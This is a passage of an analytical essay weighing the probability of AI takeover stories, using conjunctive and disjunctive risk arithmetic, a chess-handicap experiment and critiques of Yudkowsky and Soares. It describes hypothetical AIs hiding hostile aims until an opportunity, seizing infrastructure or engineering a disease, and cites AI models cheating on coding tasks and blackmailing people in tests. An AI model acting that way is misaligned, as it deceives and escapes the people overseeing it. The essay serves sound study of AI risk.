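The composite story needs all six of its steps, from wanting resources to leaving people no room. Suppose each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all six would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A story can be unlikely as a whole even if each of its steps is likely. If a story has six steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 53% chance. At 80% per step, that falls to 26%, so small differences in the guesses matter a lot.

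Detail can make a story seem more likely because it makes the events easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. But Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that the average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break.

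The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and a takeover story likewise gives its readers a reason for the takeover. Readers told only that "an AI takes control of the power grid" may wonder how it could. If the AI first causes a disease and then offers a cure, they have an answer, and the takeover may seem more likely even though the plot has become more specific.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can mislead too. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives two reasons why such calculations often come out too low. People don't adjust enough for what they would learn from the earlier stages. For example, a candidate who has survived four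 stages is stronger than they thought. They may also overlook other ways to reach a stage.

Both points apply to takeover stories. An AI that had gained control of infrastructure and could run it without people would be very hard to stop. If the last two steps each had a 95% chance by then, the total would rise from 26% to 37%. The calculation is valid in principle, but it requires estimating the chance of each step in a world where the earlier ones have happened, and such a world is hard to imagine properly.

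The researcher Joe Carlsmith has used this method for AI risk in general. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives his work as an example of a model in which several conditions must all hold. He multiplied the chances of six premises, which ranged from 40 to 95%, and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

### Many routes to one end

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on any one story. They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories to show how many paths lead to ruin. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares writes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding ruin takes a narrow course. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

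If any one of several routes is enough, the chances build up. With five independent routes at 10% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Even if a critic shows that each route will probably fail, the chance of the outcome could still be 41%. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the conclusion because one plot is unlikely.

But small errors build up here as well, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes can make almost any outcome look likely. If the five routes had a 5% chance each, their combined chance would be 23%. With twelve routes, it would be 46% at 5% each and 72% at 10% each. Adding routes makes the conclusion seem stronger even when nobody has examined any of them closely.

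The routes may also share a step. Suppose all five need AI to become self-sufficient, and that this has a 30% chance. The total can't then exceed 30%, however many routes there are. For each route to keep its 10% chance overall, it would have to succeed a third of the time once AI was self-sufficient. If the routes were otherwise independent, the total would be

0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁵) ≈ 0.26.

So the shared step lowers the total from 41% to 26%, although each route is just as likely as before. The six steps at 80% also gave 26%, but that is a coincidence.

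Self-sufficiency could come about in several ways, such as through robot factories or microscopic machines. If there were four independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 34%. But these ways aren't independent either, because rebuilding from salvage needs capable robots, and so does any plan to use people until machines can replace them. If robots kept breaking down, several of these plans would fail together.

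MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI with strong scientific abilities could quickly outperform people, and calls this claim disjunctive because any of several advantages, such as speed, would be enough. This is a reason to expect very capable AI, but it doesn't provide several independent ways for that AI to keep a power grid running. An AI that is faster than people and one that is better at mathematics would both need somebody or something to replace a transformer.

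*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. AI research might hit a scientific barrier, or people might ban it. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might stop it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. If each had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all four failed would be about 6%. To bring that below 1%, each would need more than a 68% chance of working.

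The philosophers argue that these survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction, so skeptics should have to defend them too. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly invite unconvinced readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well. That is a fair exercise, but it would be a bad test of which outcome is more likely, because any detailed story is improbable, whether it ends well or badly. The likelihood of each outcome depends on the total chance of all the stories that end that way, including those nobody has thought of.

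Cappelen and colleagues don't list AI's need for human workers as a separate defense. They consider the next few thousand years, over which that need might only cause a delay. But a thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to someone asking about the next twenty years.

### What chess can and cannot predict

Arbital's example of a chess spectator who can predict the winner but not the moves also appears in arguments about how a takeover would end. The AI safety educator Robert Miles has used a similar comparison to argue that there is no point in detailing a fight with a superintelligence.

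The writer titotal tested this against the chess program Stockfish. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (titotal) describes an amateur rated about 1,100 playing the program, which is rated about 3,549. The ratings give the amateur less than one chance in a million of winning an ordinary game. titotal then removed some of Stockfish's pieces before the first move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's advantage in material | Games titotal won |
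|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About half |
| A queen | 30% | About 90% |

titotal beat the chess engine Stockfish, which played without its queen, by avoiding big mistakes and trading pieces at every chance until the extra queen decided the game. A large enough advantage can therefore make up for an enormous difference in skill.

Stockfish isn't the best opponent for this test, however. It chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that would fool only a weak player. Programmers have trained versions of another chess engine, Leela, to start without a queen against human players, and these do far better, even against strong players. An AI trying to take over might also study its opponents' weaknesses.

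An advantage is also worth less to someone who can't use it. titotal quotes the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a player near master level but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old. People own nearly all the world's factories and weapons, but these would help them less if they didn't recognize the danger or couldn't agree on what to do.

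Still, no chess player can win with only a king, because a king can't deliver checkmate alone. Skill helps a player find a winning plan only if one exists. The spectator is confident partly because both players normally start with the same pieces. Another reason is that the results of many thousands of games show how well ratings predict who wins, but no such results exist for people against a superintelligence.

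The rules of a real contest between an AI and humanity are also partly unknown. We don't know whether a week of experiments could produce microscopic factories, which is like playing chess without knowing whether a pawn can become a queen. titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal and new technology would all favor the more intelligent side. But an AI that people discovered early would start in a terrible position, because it would still rely on them for electricity.

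A commenter on the post replied that a superintelligence wouldn't let anyone know there was a fight until it had already guaranteed its victory. If so, the AI might start from a much better position, because it could wait until companies and governments had put it in charge of robot factories, as they do in *AI 2027*. It would then be reasonable to predict that the stronger player wins, but most of the story would be about how the AI got into that position. The chess analogy is a good answer to someone who says a takeover is impossible because they can't see how it would work, but it gives no reason to think that an AI could win from any position.

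### Whether anyone could show the stories to be wrong

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think Yudkowsky and Soares use stories in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the question. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) opens by acknowledging that critics think the founders' work will destroy the world.

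Critics point out that one of the book's three parts is entirely the story of Sable. The chapter on why AI would be misaligned includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but it describes almost no experiments on real systems. Readers have to work out the premises for themselves.

The critics want Yudkowsky and Soares to offer a theory that makes testable predictions about today's AI systems, not to produce a hostile superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and afterwards insisted that their theory had always been compatible with both. If a theory fits any result, these results are not evidence for it. Barnett and colleagues say the method is closer to theology than to science because it relies on abstract reasoning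 about idealized, immensely powerful beings.

Some critics also object to the idea that an AI that seems friendly might only be pretending. They argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of a plot.

The sudden jump in ability that Collier complains about is one place where the story substitutes for an argument. A reader who has just read about Sable making the jump may not notice that no argument was given for it.

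In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one defender replied that people can also learn about the future through logic. Some dangerous behavior might not appear until AI is very capable, so its absence today would be weak evidence against it. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behavior in experiments, people dismiss the experiments as artificial, even though the experiments were meant only to show that the behavior is plausible.

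Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence on their book's website, including cases of AI models cheating on coding tasks and blackmailing people in tests. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior looks human, not alien. Another commenter on the forum thought this missed the point, because a person who became superintelligent could also be dangerous. Most takeover stories would still work if the AI had only an ordinary human desire for power.

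The cookie example is persuasive partly because people have long experience with coworkers and know that poisoners are rare. They have no such experience with superintelligences, though Barnett and colleagues are right that this lack isn't evidence of a plot.

Friendly behavior is weak evidence either way if both theories predict it. Suppose an AI with good aims would behave well in 99% of conversations, and one that was hiding bad aims would do so in 95%. Seeing it behave well once would multiply the odds that it was hiding something by

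0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96,

which hardly changes them. If the bad behavior came at random, enough conversations would eventually show the difference. But an AI might wait for an opportunity that no ordinary conversation offers, and then even a million of them would reveal very little.

Surprising bad behavior can also have more than one explanation. The break-ins by AI systems in 2026 make it harder to argue that companies fix such problems as they appear, but an AI with no lasting aims could also have caused the break-ins. A useful test would be one in which AIs with lasting aims behaved differently from AIs without them.

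The charge that these stories can't be tested is much weaker against their physical parts. Researchers can count robots, measure how often they break down, and find out how many technicians a chip factory employs. Cotra and Lee have both said which results would change their minds about self-sufficient AI. It is far harder to say what evidence would convince Yudkowsky and Soares that a powerful AI was safe.

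### What finding a hole does

A critic who shows that a step is impossible refutes every story that needs it, but the conclusion can still hold if another story works without that step. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, ruling one out lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 41% to 34%. But if all five depend on self-sufficient AI, halving the chance of such AI from 30% to 15% also halves the overall chance, from 26% to 13%, and ruling it out reduces the overall chance to zero.

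The chemical objections to diamond machines affect only the stories that rely on them, because an AI might use robots or modified algae instead. AI's need for human workers affects many more stories, but how many depends on the conclusion being drawn. An AI that can't maintain its machines without people couldn't kill everyone and keep running. It could still carelessly kill everyone and then break down, or rule while people do the repairs, so both extinction and a permanent loss of control remain possible.

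Authors can also fix a gap in a story, and critics may then feel that they are criticizing a story that keeps changing. But a fix usually adds a step. Sable's three-year wait for machines to replace its workers solves the upkeep problem in Bostrom's plot, but it also gives people time to discover the plan. If people had a 2% chance of discovering the plan each month, and discovery always ended it, the wait would cut Sable's chance of success by about half.
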